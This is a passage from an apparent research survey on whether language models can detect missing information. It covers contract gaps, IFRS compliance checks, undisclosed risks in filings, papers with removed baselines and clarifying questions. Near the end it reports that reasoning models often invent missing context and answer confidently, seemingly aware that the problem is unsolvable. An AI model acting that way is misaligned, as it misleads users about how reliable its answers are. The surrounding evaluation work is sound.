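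Choosing among four answers is a form of judging, so the result is compatible with the poor lists in Chen and colleagues' tests. Readers knew that a clause was missing, where it belonged and which dispute it would settle. In the law firm's contract, even the heading "Settlement" remained. In a related test with 145 contracts, the models had to write the missing provision. Another model graded them 61% accurate, compared with 53% when they saw only the description of the dispute.

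A reviewer whose contract has no marked gaps must first think of what might be missing. If she considers 60 clauses that a contract of this kind might contain, and wrongly decides 5% of the time that a clause is needed, she will report about three false gaps in a contract that lacks nothing. Arbel and Hoffman's test couldn't reveal this problem, because every contract had a gap and nobody had to point it out. Marking the gaps also helped in Fu and colleagues' tests with deleted lines, even though the documents were otherwise the same.

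A hidden clause may also leave more evidence than one the parties never wrote. A booking contract for a rapper's concert, another of the three, still included a line elsewhere that cancelling the show "does not affect the right of Agency to Commission", which reveals much of the hidden clause. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that artificial gaps may differ from natural ones, but they think artificial gaps could be either easier or harder to fill, because people tend to write down the terms that aren't obvious.

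### Rules, comparable cases and general knowledge

A model can often recognise what belongs in a document when given a cue, and the most dependable cue is a written rule. *In With the Old* (2026) describes a document-drafting system that gives a model a draft and instructions for that type of document. The model returns questions about whatever the draft lacks. Its prompt forbids it to ask for anything outside the instructions. This should reduce false alarms, but it also prevents the model from reporting gaps that the instructions' writers overlooked.

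Where no official rule exists, an expert can write one. *W-RAG* (2026) used a practitioner's checklist of the minimum that any company policy should contain, including its scope, who is responsible for what, how to escalate a problem and how often to review the policy. Because the list is general enough to apply to every policy, it is easy to reuse but does not cover specifics such as the lithium batteries in a particular warehouse.

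Comparable cases can supply more specific items. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, asked a 14-billion-parameter model to list what a good answer to a health question should include, and compared its lists with ones that physicians had written. The model's lists matched poorly, but they improved when it first saw the physicians' lists for similar questions. Experts had already decided what mattered in those cases, whereas a reviewer working from ordinary documents has to infer it from what most of them include. Researchers have done this with product descriptions to generate questions about missing details.

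Dhole and Agichtein score two errors separately when they compare a model's list with an expert physician's. An item on the physician's list counts as missed if nothing on the model's list is similar enough to it, and an item on the model's list counts as invented if it resembles nothing on the physician's list. The second measure penalises a model for including something useful that the physician forgot.

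A model can use its general knowledge to list expected content without rules or examples, but evidence on the quality of such lists is mixed. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two answers using criteria written either by the models themselves or by people. Accuracy was 27 percentage points higher with the human criteria. The models checked explicit demands well but often failed to state implicit ones. For instance, a request for a walking tour for elderly people implies rest breaks and accessible routes. The researchers had selected difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer or better presented, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary work.

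*FinAutoRubric* (2026) has a more encouraging result from financial research. Existing methods for generating criteria named between 47% and 95% of the experts' items, whether or not they also gave the correct figure. Finding omissions mostly requires naming the item, since a reviewer who knows that a report should state the company's debt can look for it without knowing the amount.

A list can name many of the right topics and still be a poor guide to what a document lacks. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026), researchers altered responses until they passed every item on a model-written list, then scored them against an expert's list. Of the three models that wrote lists, only Opus-5 produced a significant improvement (11%). Responses altered to fail the expert's list also lost 40% to 65% of the items they had passed on the model-written lists. The model-written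 lists were therefore better for detecting damage to a response than for specifying what would improve it.

All of these comparisons treat the expert's list as correct. Most also test the model without giving it a worked answer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, points this out about the comparisons it covers. For the clinical notes, by contrast, Fox and colleagues' model had the transcript and recovered nearly every fact on the human lists.

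### A list for a machine-learning paper

The invented paper from the start reports 71% on a reading test and calls it "a substantial gain". Suppose its new method also trains the model on twice as much text as usual. A reviewer collects the checklist of the conference that will publish the paper, forty comparable papers, and a list that a model wrote when asked what such papers should report. She takes from the forty papers any item that more than half of them include.

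| Possible item | Conference checklist | Comparable papers | Model's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the same model without the method | No | Yes (36 of 40) | Yes |
| Result on a second reading test | No | Yes (30 of 40) | No |
| Variation between repeated runs | Yes | No (14 of 40) | Yes |
| Licence for the training text | Yes | No (5 of 40) | No |
| Check for test questions in the training text | No | No (6 of 40) | Yes |
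| Average human score on the test | No | No (8 of 40) | Yes |
| Ordinary training on the same amount of text | No | No (3 of 40) | No |

The checklist is enough to show that the paper breaks a rule by not stating the licence, though this has no bearing on whether the method works. The checklist omits the baseline score, perhaps because its writers assumed that nobody would forget it. Comparable papers are good evidence that a baseline is expected, but they won't include a check that most of the field neglects. Only the model's list includes checking whether the test questions were in the training text, in which case the tested model may simply have memorised the answers. That list also includes a human score, which the paper doesn't need to support its claim.

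The last item is on none of the lists because it depends on a detail of this paper. The extra text might explain the whole gain. To find that omission, the reviewer has to start from the claim and ask what else could have produced the result. She could also ask a model that question, which is narrower than "what should a paper like this contain?"

Chen and colleagues' results suggest pooling the candidates and having a model judge each one separately, with the paper's claim in front of it. They also suggest that the pool shouldn't come from one model alone. When they drew ten lists from the same model and had it filter the combined entries, the ten lists together contained at most 55% of the right answers, and the filtered result was no better than a single attempt. (The table of results labels this the word-list task, but the scores match the synonyms.)

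They filtered the program tests more effectively by discarding any set that rejected a program already known to be correct. Wrongful rejections fell from between 58% and 92% to 5% or less, although this discarded most of the test sets. The reviewer could likewise try her list on a few papers that experts consider complete and drop whatever those papers lack. That would remove the human score, but it might also remove the check for leaked test questions if those papers lack it too. She should therefore look at each item before dropping it.

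*Rubricon* (2026) describes a way to search for items missing from the list. A model writes a response that satisfies the current list, a separate reviewer says what the response lacks, and another prompt turns the valid complaints into new items. This prompt also filters out complaints that matter only to the approach the response took. To apply the method here, a model would write a paper that meets every item so far, and the reviewer could then criticise a specific experiment, including its doubled training text.

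## How well do models find missing risks, undisclosed terms and absent baselines?

Even with a good list of expected content, a reviewer still has to show that an item is missing from the document. This is quick when checking a short clinical note for an allergy, but harder with a company's accounts, which may meet a single disclosure rule partly in a paragraph near the front and partly in a table near the back. A reviewer who overlooks the table will wrongly report an omission.

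### Matching an accounting rule to a set of accounts

Companies in many countries prepare their accounts under the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). The standards run to thousands of paragraphs, so auditors have an unusually full written list of what accounts should contain. Software for checking accounts against the standards usually retrieves the passages that seem to deal with a requirement, then asks a language model whether they meet it.

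The retrieval step relies on an encoder, a small neural network that converts a text into a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The program compares the list for a requirement, $r$, with the list for a passage, $d$, by taking the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(r,d)=\frac{r\cdot d}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The result is close to 1 when the lists point in nearly the same direction. The program ranks the passages by this number and keeps the top few. A high-ranking passage is probably about the same subject as the requirement but may not meet it.

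*Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of this kind, developed with the accounting firm PwC Germany. The system retrieves five passages for each requirement, and the model must answer "no" unless they meet every part of it. On 100 requirements from ten reports, GPT-4 had an F1 score of about 72%, averaged over eight prompts and weighted by how common each answer was. PwC's auditors had answered "no" for 82 of the 100 requirements, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 74%.

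GPT-4 is a very old model, but the auditors' answers are still informative. Berger and colleagues describe the reports as IFRS-compliant, yet the auditors found that the passages fell short of most of the sampled requirements. Some of the required content was probably elsewhere in the reports. Some requirements may also not have applied to the company, and the auditors had no separate label for those cases.

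*IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger public test with three labels. If a rule requires a company to state its total cash payments for leases, a paragraph about revenue is labeled "not applicable", a paragraph that describes the leases without giving the amount is labeled "not complied", and one that gives the amount is labeled "complied". Each label applies to a single paragraph, so a company with a paragraph labeled "not complied" may have stated the amount in another paragraph.

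The researchers took 3,489 paragraphs of IFRS rules and 39,404 passages from 329 sets of accounts filed in Canada. They retrieved the five most similar rules for each of 4,000 randomly chosen passages, which produced 19,998 usable pairs. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled every pair. The researchers accepted a label without a human check when all three models agreed. Junior accounting analysts, supervised by two specialists, labelled the 8,837 pairs on which the models disagreed.

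Across the whole set, 4.4% of pairs are labelled "complied" and 36.8% "not complied". Akasukpe and colleagues explain that one paragraph rarely satisfies a requirement in full. A company could follow every rule and still get mostly "not complied" labels.

The main results cover only the disputed pairs. Weighted F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is. The first row of the table follows from the analysts' labels, 73.9% of which were "not applicable".

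| Method | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "not applicable" | 73.9% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.3% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.7% | 71.3% |
| Majority vote of the three | 64.1% | 67.1% |
| CROWDLAB, a standard method of combining labels | 79.1% | 72.0% |
| Classifier trained on the analysts' labels | 82.4% | 81.7% |

GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" for 95.5% of the disputed pairs, while the analysts chose that label for 15.8%, so at least five in six of its "not complied" answers were wrong. The disputed pairs exaggerate the problem, because a model that often disagrees with the other two creates many of the disputes. Its errors also lowered the majority vote's score below Gemini's.

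CROWDLAB was more accurate overall than any single model, but its F1 score for "not complied" was zero, which means it didn't correctly identify a single case of non-compliance. A hospital or bank that chose a checking tool by overall accuracy could end up with one that never finds a gap.

The researchers' classifier did much better. It takes the three models' probabilities and an encoding of the rule and the passage, and learns from the analysts' labels when to override a model's answer. It scored 72.7% with the probabilities alone. Most of the improvement came from adding the encoding, presumably because each model is unreliable on particular subjects.

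The classifier's score of 81.7% depends on uncertain labels. On 161 pairs that all three analysts labelled, any two of them agreed 65.8% of the time on average. Those pairs were harder than usual because they included the ones on which the three models had given three different answers, but a single analyst labelled most of the others. Some of the test passages may also have been in the classifier's training data, paired with different rules, so its performance on an unfamiliar company's accounts could be lower.

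### Why "not found" is weak evidence of "missing"

A perfect judge would still produce false omissions if the retrieval step gave it the wrong passages. Akasukpe and colleagues tested retrieval by ranking all 39,404 passages by relevance to a given rule. Recall@15 measures how often a passage that the analysts marked as relevant appears in the top 15. The best result was 45.3%, on rules excluded from the encoder's final training.

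Suppose 100 rules apply to a company and it has met 95 of them. If the retrieval step finds the right passage 45% of the time, the judge confirms about 43 of the 95 and reports the other 52 as missing, along with the five real omissions. Fewer than one in ten of its "missing" verdicts are then right. Even if retrieval succeeded 95% of the time, about half of those verdicts would be wrong.

A "met" verdict doesn't have this weakness, because once the judge has found a sentence with the total lease payments, any other passages the program failed to retrieve don't matter.

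The 45.3% figure probably understates how well retrieval would work in an ordinary audit. The encoder had to search the accounts of 329 companies at once, while an auditor usually searches one company's, which in this collection average about 120 passages. Recall was 27.5% on rules that the encoder had seen in training, although one would expect it to be higher on those than on unseen rules. There were only 106 unseen rules, so the 45.3% figure may depend heavily on which rules they were.

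With so few passages, a reviewer could skip retrieval and have the models judge every passage against every rule. Akasukpe and colleagues estimate that asking all three models about one pair costs at least $0.003, or about $1,250 for an average set of accounts. This is affordable for an audit, but checking every passage gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of passages, and its errors are independent, it has a 70% chance of accepting at least one of 120 passages for a rule that the company hasn't met, so a real omission would usually look like compliance. The reviewer can limit this by requiring a quotation for each "met" verdict and reading it, because an irrelevant quotation is easy to spot.

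Neither approach works well when several passages together meet a requirement. Someone has to combine the partial answers, and the IFRS test doesn't cover that step.

### When the missing fact is outside the document

A company can follow a disclosure checklist and still leave out the real reason for its results. For example, it might credit its growth to customer demand without mentioning that it recorded sales too early or gave buyers unusually long to pay. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 294 passages from company filings connected with enforcement cases by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies. Annotators used the SEC's findings and the companies' corrected accounts to fill in the missing context and label the passages.

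The models had to classify each passage as misleading or not, using only its text. GPT-5.5 flagged 4.1% of the passages. The best model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen with reasoning, flagged 24.5%.

These detection rates are very low, but every passage in the task was misleading, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare them with. The Qwen model may have had a higher rate than GPT-5.5 because it was better at recognizing misleading passages, or only because it was more likely to flag any passage.

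GPT-5.5's answers are also more reasonable than its score suggests. An honest company whose customers wanted more of its products could write the same sentence about demand. If only one such passage in a hundred conceals misconduct, "not misleading" is the right answer until the reader has other evidence. An auditor would look for that evidence in sales contracts and delivery records.

In another of the benchmark's tasks, the models saw the company's explanation together with its original and corrected figures. They judged between 97% and 100% of the explanations misleading. But there were only 34 explanations, again all misleading, so the result doesn't prove that the corrected figures helped. Liu and colleagues also asked the models for the true cause of each change in performance. The models' answers shared few words with the reference answers, although word overlap is a crude way to grade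 an explanation.

### Comparing risk disclosures with what went wrong

Public records of accidents and other harms can reveal risks that a company never disclosed. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports, to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched each company's filings over the next 12 months.

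They found only four incidents specifically identified in the filings, and three more for which a filing reported a related lawsuit or other legal matter. The seven disclosures mostly involved formal legal action or large financial effects, such as a reported $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business.

Chincholikar and Chawla classified the filings themselves, so their study measures what companies disclose and doesn't test a model. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 for the classification. They sorted incidents and disclosures into 24 types of risk, then checked whether the company had disclosed the same type before the incident or in its next filing. Claude agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 passages from filings (kappa = 0.89). For 950 of 1,901 incidents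 (50%), the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after.

The share of incidents that count as undisclosed depends almost entirely on what the researchers expected the filings to contain:

| What the filings had to contain | Study | Incidents without it |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of technology or the same kind of harm | Chincholikar and Chawla | 7% |
| Any harm from AI | Allmendinger and colleagues | 26% |
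| A risk in the same one of 7 broad domains | Allmendinger and colleagues | 42% |
| A risk of the same one of 24 types | Allmendinger and colleagues | 50% |
| The same kind of technology and the same kind of harm | Chincholikar and Chawla | 70% |
| The incident itself or a related legal matter | Chincholikar and Chawla | 98% |

The two studies used different incidents and periods, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The 7% is especially low because a company only had to discuss the technology involved, and because Alphabet and Meta, which write a lot about AI in their filings, account for more than half of the 307 incidents.

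These figures don't show that any company broke the law. US companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and an incident can badly hurt someone without affecting the share price. Allmendinger and colleagues describe two incidents involving Alphabet in November 2024. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings had warned about the first type of harm but not the second.

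This pattern holds more widely. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to things like the information ecosystem or democratic processes. Nearly all companies leave out the second kind of risk, so a reviewer needs the record of incidents to notice the omission. Of the 1,049 incidents whose risk type the company had not previously disclosed, only 99 led to a disclosure in its next filings.

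Both studies depend on a search, as the accounting systems do. Allmendinger and colleagues looked for sentences that name AI or an AI technique, so a company that described a risk without mentioning the technology would count as silent. Chincholikar and Chawla tested their search by reading in full all the relevant filings for 40 incidents where it had found no specific disclosure, and they found nothing it had missed. But 40 is a small sample, and the true miss rate could still be as high as 7%. At that rate, the search would have missed about 20 disclosures among the 300 apparently silent cases, compared with the seven they found.

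### Terms missing from a contract

*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) introduces its test of contract review with a dispute between the builder Perini and a casino. Their contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost profits), and Perini became liable for $14.5 million, more than twenty times its fee.

The test itself, called CLAUSE, covers two narrower types of omission. In an "in-text" omission, the contract refers to something it doesn't supply, such as a term it never defines. In a "legal" omission, the contract lacks something that US law requires. The missing waiver seems to fit neither type, because no law required it and a contract can be consistent without one.

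Roy Choudhury and colleagues had a Gemini model alter contracts from two public collections, one of commercial contracts and one mostly of confidentiality agreements. Another Gemini model kept only the alterations that created a strong contradiction. Three language-technology researchers, none of them lawyers, then reviewed a quarter of the examples and accepted 98.6% of them. A legal expert confirmed that the categories were realistic but did not check the individual examples.

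This selection probably makes the omissions easier to find than most. An attentive reader can notice a deleted definition when another clause still uses the term, just as they can notice a missing baseline from the words "a substantial gain".

In the simplest task, models had to say whether a contract contained any discrepancy. For in-text omissions in the commercial contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 95.8% but a precision of only 49.6%. Flagging every contract would have given about the same precision, because about half were unaltered. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

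| Model | Commercial contracts: detection / false alarms | Confidentiality agreements: detection / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 81% | 89% / 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% / 73% | 77% / 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% / 95% | 97% / 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% / 88% | 17% / 70% |

None of the models could usefully tell the altered commercial contracts from the originals. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged nearly everything. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the only substantial success, on the confidentiality agreements, where it flagged 77% of the altered versions and 60% of the originals.

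Some of the false alarms may point to real mistakes, since real contracts contain them. But the altered versions should contain the same mistakes plus a new one, so this can't explain why GPT-4o-mini and Llama flagged the originals more often than the altered versions. Some other difference between the two groups of documents may have affected the answers, and the results for those two models are hard to interpret.

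In a harder task, the models had to quote the text of each discrepancy and explain it. Without a worked example, they missed between 58.6% and 80.8% of the in-text omissions in the commercial contracts. All four models missed a larger share of omissions than of any other in-text flaw, although inconsistent terminology was nearly as hard. Between 70.6% and 84.9% of the passages they quoted matched no planted omission.

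The scoring may partly explain the high miss rate. A quotation counts as correct if it shares a sentence with the passage in the answer key, but omitted text has no sentence to quote. A model could notice that a term has no definition, quote the clause that uses the term, and get no credit because the key points to the definitions section. Adding a worked example didn't reliably help. Llama's miss rate fell from 77.5% to 70.3%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 58.6% to 65.2%.

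The models in this test are small or old by current standards, and newer ones may do much better. But an ordinary program can already catch many in-text omissions by listing every defined term and cross-reference in a contract and checking that each has a matching definition or section. It would find the undefined term but not Perini's missing waiver. To notice that, a reviewer needs similar contracts or an idea of what could go wrong.

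Models can also report that a clause is missing when it is there, as in the accounting retrieval problem. Tests that ask models to find existing clauses measure how often they make this mistake, but a good score doesn't show that a model would check for the waiver without being prompted.

### Papers with their baselines removed

*Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents LimitGen, a test of whether models notice flaws added to good research papers. The researchers chose 500 experimental papers on language technology from spring 2024. Experts decided which flaws could plausibly be added to each paper, and GPT-4o rewrote the relevant sections. To remove a baseline, it deleted the experiment, the analysis and every comparison with that method. Human validators checked the results and revised 112 of the 1,000 examples.

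The flaws belong to eleven types under four headings: methodology, experimental design, analysis of results, and literature. Only 62 examples lack a baseline. Others lack a dataset, an evaluation measure or an ablation study, which tests how much each component of a method contributes. About a third of the examples contain errors of commission, such as using an unsuitable method in place of a suitable one. The overall scores are therefore weak evidence of how well models find missing baselines.

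Xu and colleagues told the models which of the four headings to examine, and counted a success if one of a model's top three criticisms named the right type of flaw. They also tested MARG, a system of AI agents that split the review among themselves. In a second condition, each system could consult related papers.

| Reviewer | Without related papers | With related papers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 47.1% | 48.3% |
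| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.1% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o | 52.0% | 64.2% |
| MARG (GPT-4o-mini agents) | 68.1% | 77.9% |
| Human experts | 86.0% | not tested |

The human score comes from two experts tested on a sample of 50 examples. Because the experts had helped build the test, they knew what kinds of damage to expect, and an ordinary peer reviewer might do worse.

The system searched the academic database Semantic Scholar for related papers to use as comparable documents. GPT-4o-mini chose the five most relevant results, and the system extracted what they reported about their methods and experiments. GPT-4o gained 12.2 points from this material, while Qwen and Llama gained very little. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model needs strong reasoning to use it.

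In a small study of two other fields, GPT-4o also found more flaws with related papers than without them. It found eight of 16 flaws instead of five in biomedical papers, and nine of 16 instead of six in papers on computer networks.

The edited papers sometimes contain a clue to what was removed. In one example, GPT-4o deleted every mention of the competing methods from a paper on recognising emotions, but left in the claim that the new method "significantly improves" the score by 1.99% on one dataset, which would lead a careful reader to ask what it improves on. A paper whose authors never ran the comparison might not contain such a claim.

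A more serious problem is that the scoring counts only successes on damaged papers. A reviewer could ignore the paper and always give the same criticisms under each heading. For experimental design, it could ask for more baselines, more datasets and an ablation study, which covers three of the four possible flaws. The other headings have only two or three types of flaw each, so three stock criticisms per heading would cover them all. If the grader accepted such general statements, this reviewer would name the right type more than 90% of the time and beat the human experts.

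The models evidently didn't do this, since they scored much lower. But many real papers could use another baseline, and a model trained on thousands of peer reviews may well recommend one regardless of what the paper contains. If it does this for 80% of all papers, it will catch about 80% of those with a missing baseline, but an editor will learn nothing about any particular paper from the recommendation.

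For LimitGen's second score, GPT-4o graded each successful criticism from 1 to 5 for how specific it was and how closely it matched the planted flaw, and failures counted as zero. Dividing the average score by the success rate gives about 4.1 for the human experts' successful criticisms and 2.5 to 2.7 for each model's. Related papers helped GPT-4o name the right type of flaw more often, but barely changed the average score of its successful criticisms.

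Xu and colleagues also compared the models' criticisms with real peer reviews of 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Of all the distinct weaknesses in GPT-4o's criticisms and the human reviews, only about 16% appeared in both, or 19% when GPT-4o had related papers. This overlap is a poor measure of error, because a model can make a good point that the reviewers missed. Experts who rated a sample of GPT-4o's criticisms saw a larger improvement with related papers. Their average rating for soundness, which covers whether a criticism is specific, logical and practical, rose from 2.84 to 3.97 out of 5.

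A better test of whether a model can notice a missing baseline would have it review both the original paper and the version with a comparison deleted, without knowing which is which. Xu and colleagues' method already produces these pairs. The model has noticed the omission if its review lists the deleted comparison as missing from the damaged version but not from the original. Reviews that call for more baselines in both versions show only a habit of requesting them.

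## What does research on clarifying questions show about recognising missing information?

Researchers who build question-asking systems have studied whether models notice missing information in requests for help, where this is easier to measure than in research papers. A clarifying question asks for information that a task needs and the request lacks. If someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, a good assistant asks what the dog weighs. It has to notice that the weight is missing and judge that the weight matters, because the message also leaves out irrelevant details, such as the dog's name.

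### What an answer is worth

*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé III, 2018) uses posts from technical help forums, where volunteers often need more detail before they can help. In its example, a user called Terry wants help with some settings on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. A volunteer could ask which version of Ubuntu Terry has, what make of wifi card Terry has, or whether Terry is running a specific build on a specific type of processor. All three questions ask for missing facts, but only the first is a good one.

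Rao and Daumé III score a question by its expected value of perfect information, an idea from decision theory:

$$\text{EVPI}(q\mid p)=\sum_{a}P(a\mid p,q)\,U(p+a)$$

Here $p$ is the post, $q$ is a question and $a$ is a possible answer. $P$ is the probability of getting that answer, and $U$ is how useful the post would be with the answer added.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Terry's post has a usefulness of 0.3. If asked for the version, Terry names an old one with probability 0.5, which raises the usefulness to 0.9, names a recent one with probability 0.4, which raises it to 0.8, or otherwise doesn't know, which leaves it at 0.3. If asked about the exact build, Terry says yes with probability 0.05, which raises the usefulness to 0.95, and otherwise says no, which raises it to 0.35.

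$$\text{version: }0.5\times0.9+0.4\times0.8+0.1\times0.3=0.80$$

$$\text{exact build: }0.05\times0.95+0.95\times0.35=0.38$$

A "yes" to the second question would be the most useful answer, but it is too unlikely to make the question worth asking. Asking about the wifi card gains nothing, even though that fact is missing, because every answer leaves the usefulness at 0.3. The formula only ranks questions. To decide whether to ask one at all, the volunteer would have to subtract 0.3 from the question's score and weigh the difference against the trouble of interrupting Terry.

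The system found the ten most similar posts in its collection and took the questions people had asked there as candidates. Neural networks estimated the probabilities and the usefulness. Technical experts then judged the candidates for 500 posts, with two experts on each post. For 27.7% of posts, the system's top choice was a question that at least one expert had called the best, compared with 17.5% for a random choice. The improvement is small, and the system is old. The experts agreed fairly well on which questions were valid (a kappa of 0.58) but hardly at all on which was best (0.15).

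### Subtracting a description from its neighbours

Majumder, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *Ask what's missing and what's useful*, separated the two judgements. They used product descriptions from Amazon, which are closer to the documents a reviewer reads. Their program collects the key phrases from the descriptions and buyers' questions for similar products, merges phrases with similar meanings, and drops the rarest. It then removes everything that the description in hand, or an earlier question about the product, already covers:

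$$\text{missing}=\text{content of similar products}\setminus\text{content of this description}$$

For a pair of Nikon binoculars, what remained after subtraction included "center focused", which a buyer might well want to know about, but also "digital camera" and a phrase about Canon, a rival brand. Subtraction finds details mentioned in descriptions of similar products, and many of them are no use to a buyer.

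A language model turned the remaining phrases into questions, such as "Is it center focused?" Majumder and colleagues found that these questions were about missing information but weren't always useful. They added a classifier, trained on 5,000 questions that people had rated for usefulness, to steer the wording. With the classifier, the example became "Is it center focused, or do you have to focus each eye individually?"

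Human raters judged that 77% of questions asked for something new when the model worked directly from the description, 87% when it worked from the subtracted list, and 89% when the classifier was added. Buyers' own questions also scored 89%, partly because some buyers hadn't read the whole description. The classifier had more effect on usefulness, with raters preferring its questions to the unsteered ones 61% of the time. Part of that preference may be for detail, because the classifier's questions were about twice as long and raters tended to find longer questions more useful.

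### Noticing a gap and naming it

Current language models can write a fluent question without any of these methods, so newer tests look at what happens before the question. They measure whether a model notices that something is missing, can name it, and chooses to ask instead of guessing. A model can have some of these abilities without the others.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) mainly tests whether a model can name the missing information. Each logic, planning or school maths problem lacks one fact that the answer depends on. In the simplest case, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the task is to work out how many she has now. The model chooses from a list of questions and succeeds if the answer to its chosen question would make the problem solvable.

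| Model | Logic | Planning | Maths in equations | Maths in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |

The maths problems involve few quantities, while a logic problem has about 38 questions to choose from and a planning problem has about 46. An ordinary search program gets 99.8% of the logic problems right if it can search ten steps deep.

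Difficulty with the logic itself doesn't seem to explain the low scores. When the researchers restored a missing fact, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved at least one completed version of every logic problem, yet it had picked the right question for only 37%. (The answers are true or false, so it could have guessed some of them.)

Li and colleagues tested noticing separately by mixing complete and incomplete problems and telling the models to answer "not sure" when a problem was incomplete. That was the right answer for 41.8% of the planning problems, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave it for 4.6%, Gemini for 1.4% and GPT-4o for 0.7%. Noticing that information was missing was only weakly related to naming it. Across models and problems, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.09 on logic problems to 0.29 on maths problems written as equations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect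 one.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and withheld up to four facts at once. For example, someone who knows only that an animal swims needs to ask about gills, eggs and feathers to tell whether it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The model asks one question at a time and decides when to stop. It succeeds if the facts it has gathered settle the answer, even if its final answer is wrong. This is a better measure than accuracy, because on an earlier medical test a mid-sized model got 60% to 70% of cases right from the incomplete information alone.

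On the logic problems, the models said only 0.6% of the time that nothing was missing. Every one of these problems was incomplete, so a model that never said "nothing" would have scored perfectly. The prompt also asked how many facts were missing, which strongly hints that some were. Newer models may well be better at noticing missing facts, but the apparent reversal of the planning result doesn't measure how much better.

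The results on naming the missing facts are less ambiguous. With two facts missing, the models underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it, and no model picked the exact set more than 40% of the time. With three missing, no model reached 20%. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues also examined the reasoning models wrote before asking their first question. Models that mentioned the relevant missing facts there were more likely to end up with enough information. A general awareness that the problem was incomplete made almost no difference, but nearly every model had that awareness, so it may have varied too little to predict anything. Still, a reviewer who reports only that "important details are missing" has probably made little progress towards finding them.

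It is also hard to measure whether models notice missing information in ordinary questions. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) asked ten models to sort questions into complete and incomplete. The title is an example of an incomplete question, since it doesn't say which championship, which year or what counts as rich. The best model was right 71% of the time on one set of questions and 77% on another that an expert had checked. It then flagged between 16% and 53% of the questions in four widely used tests as incomplete. Because the model was wrong about a quarter of the time, many of the flags in the tests with the lowest rates could be false alarms.

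### Answering anyway

A model can notice that information is missing and still guess. In *AbstentionBench*, which is also the source of the example about the dog's prednisone, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as written. For the maths and science questions, they deleted everything before the final sentence. In Janet's case, that would leave only "How many eggs does she have now?" The benchmark counts any reply that avoids a definite answer as a success, including "I don't know", so the model doesn't have to name the missing fact.

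Model size made almost no difference, with Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters doing about equally well. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made performance worse. DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1, which had this training, declined to answer 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They often invented the missing context and then solved the resulting problem.

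Their reasoning often expressed doubt before the confident answer, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but don't say so. The written doubts are weak evidence by themselves, because developers trained s1 to write "Wait" and question its own work. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as well as in the final reply, they also found more doubts about answerable questions.

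When a prompt described the situations in which a model shouldn't answer, both ordinary and reasoning models held back more often, without refusing many more good questions. This is stronger evidence that some of the failure comes from choosing to answer.

### Agents that can ask

Asking a clarifying question is more disruptive when an AI agent is halfway through a long job and its user is busy. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with instructions for tasks that agents could already do, such as office work, software repairs and jobs that combine several online tools. A model marked the separate pieces of information in each instruction, and the researchers deleted one or two of them.

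They then ran agents on the result to see whether the deletion mattered, which is a much firmer test of relevance than a rater's opinion. They called the missing information "outcome-critical" if every attempt failed and "benign" if agents reliably succeeded anyway. They threw out deletions that merely produced a different task, as when "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users".

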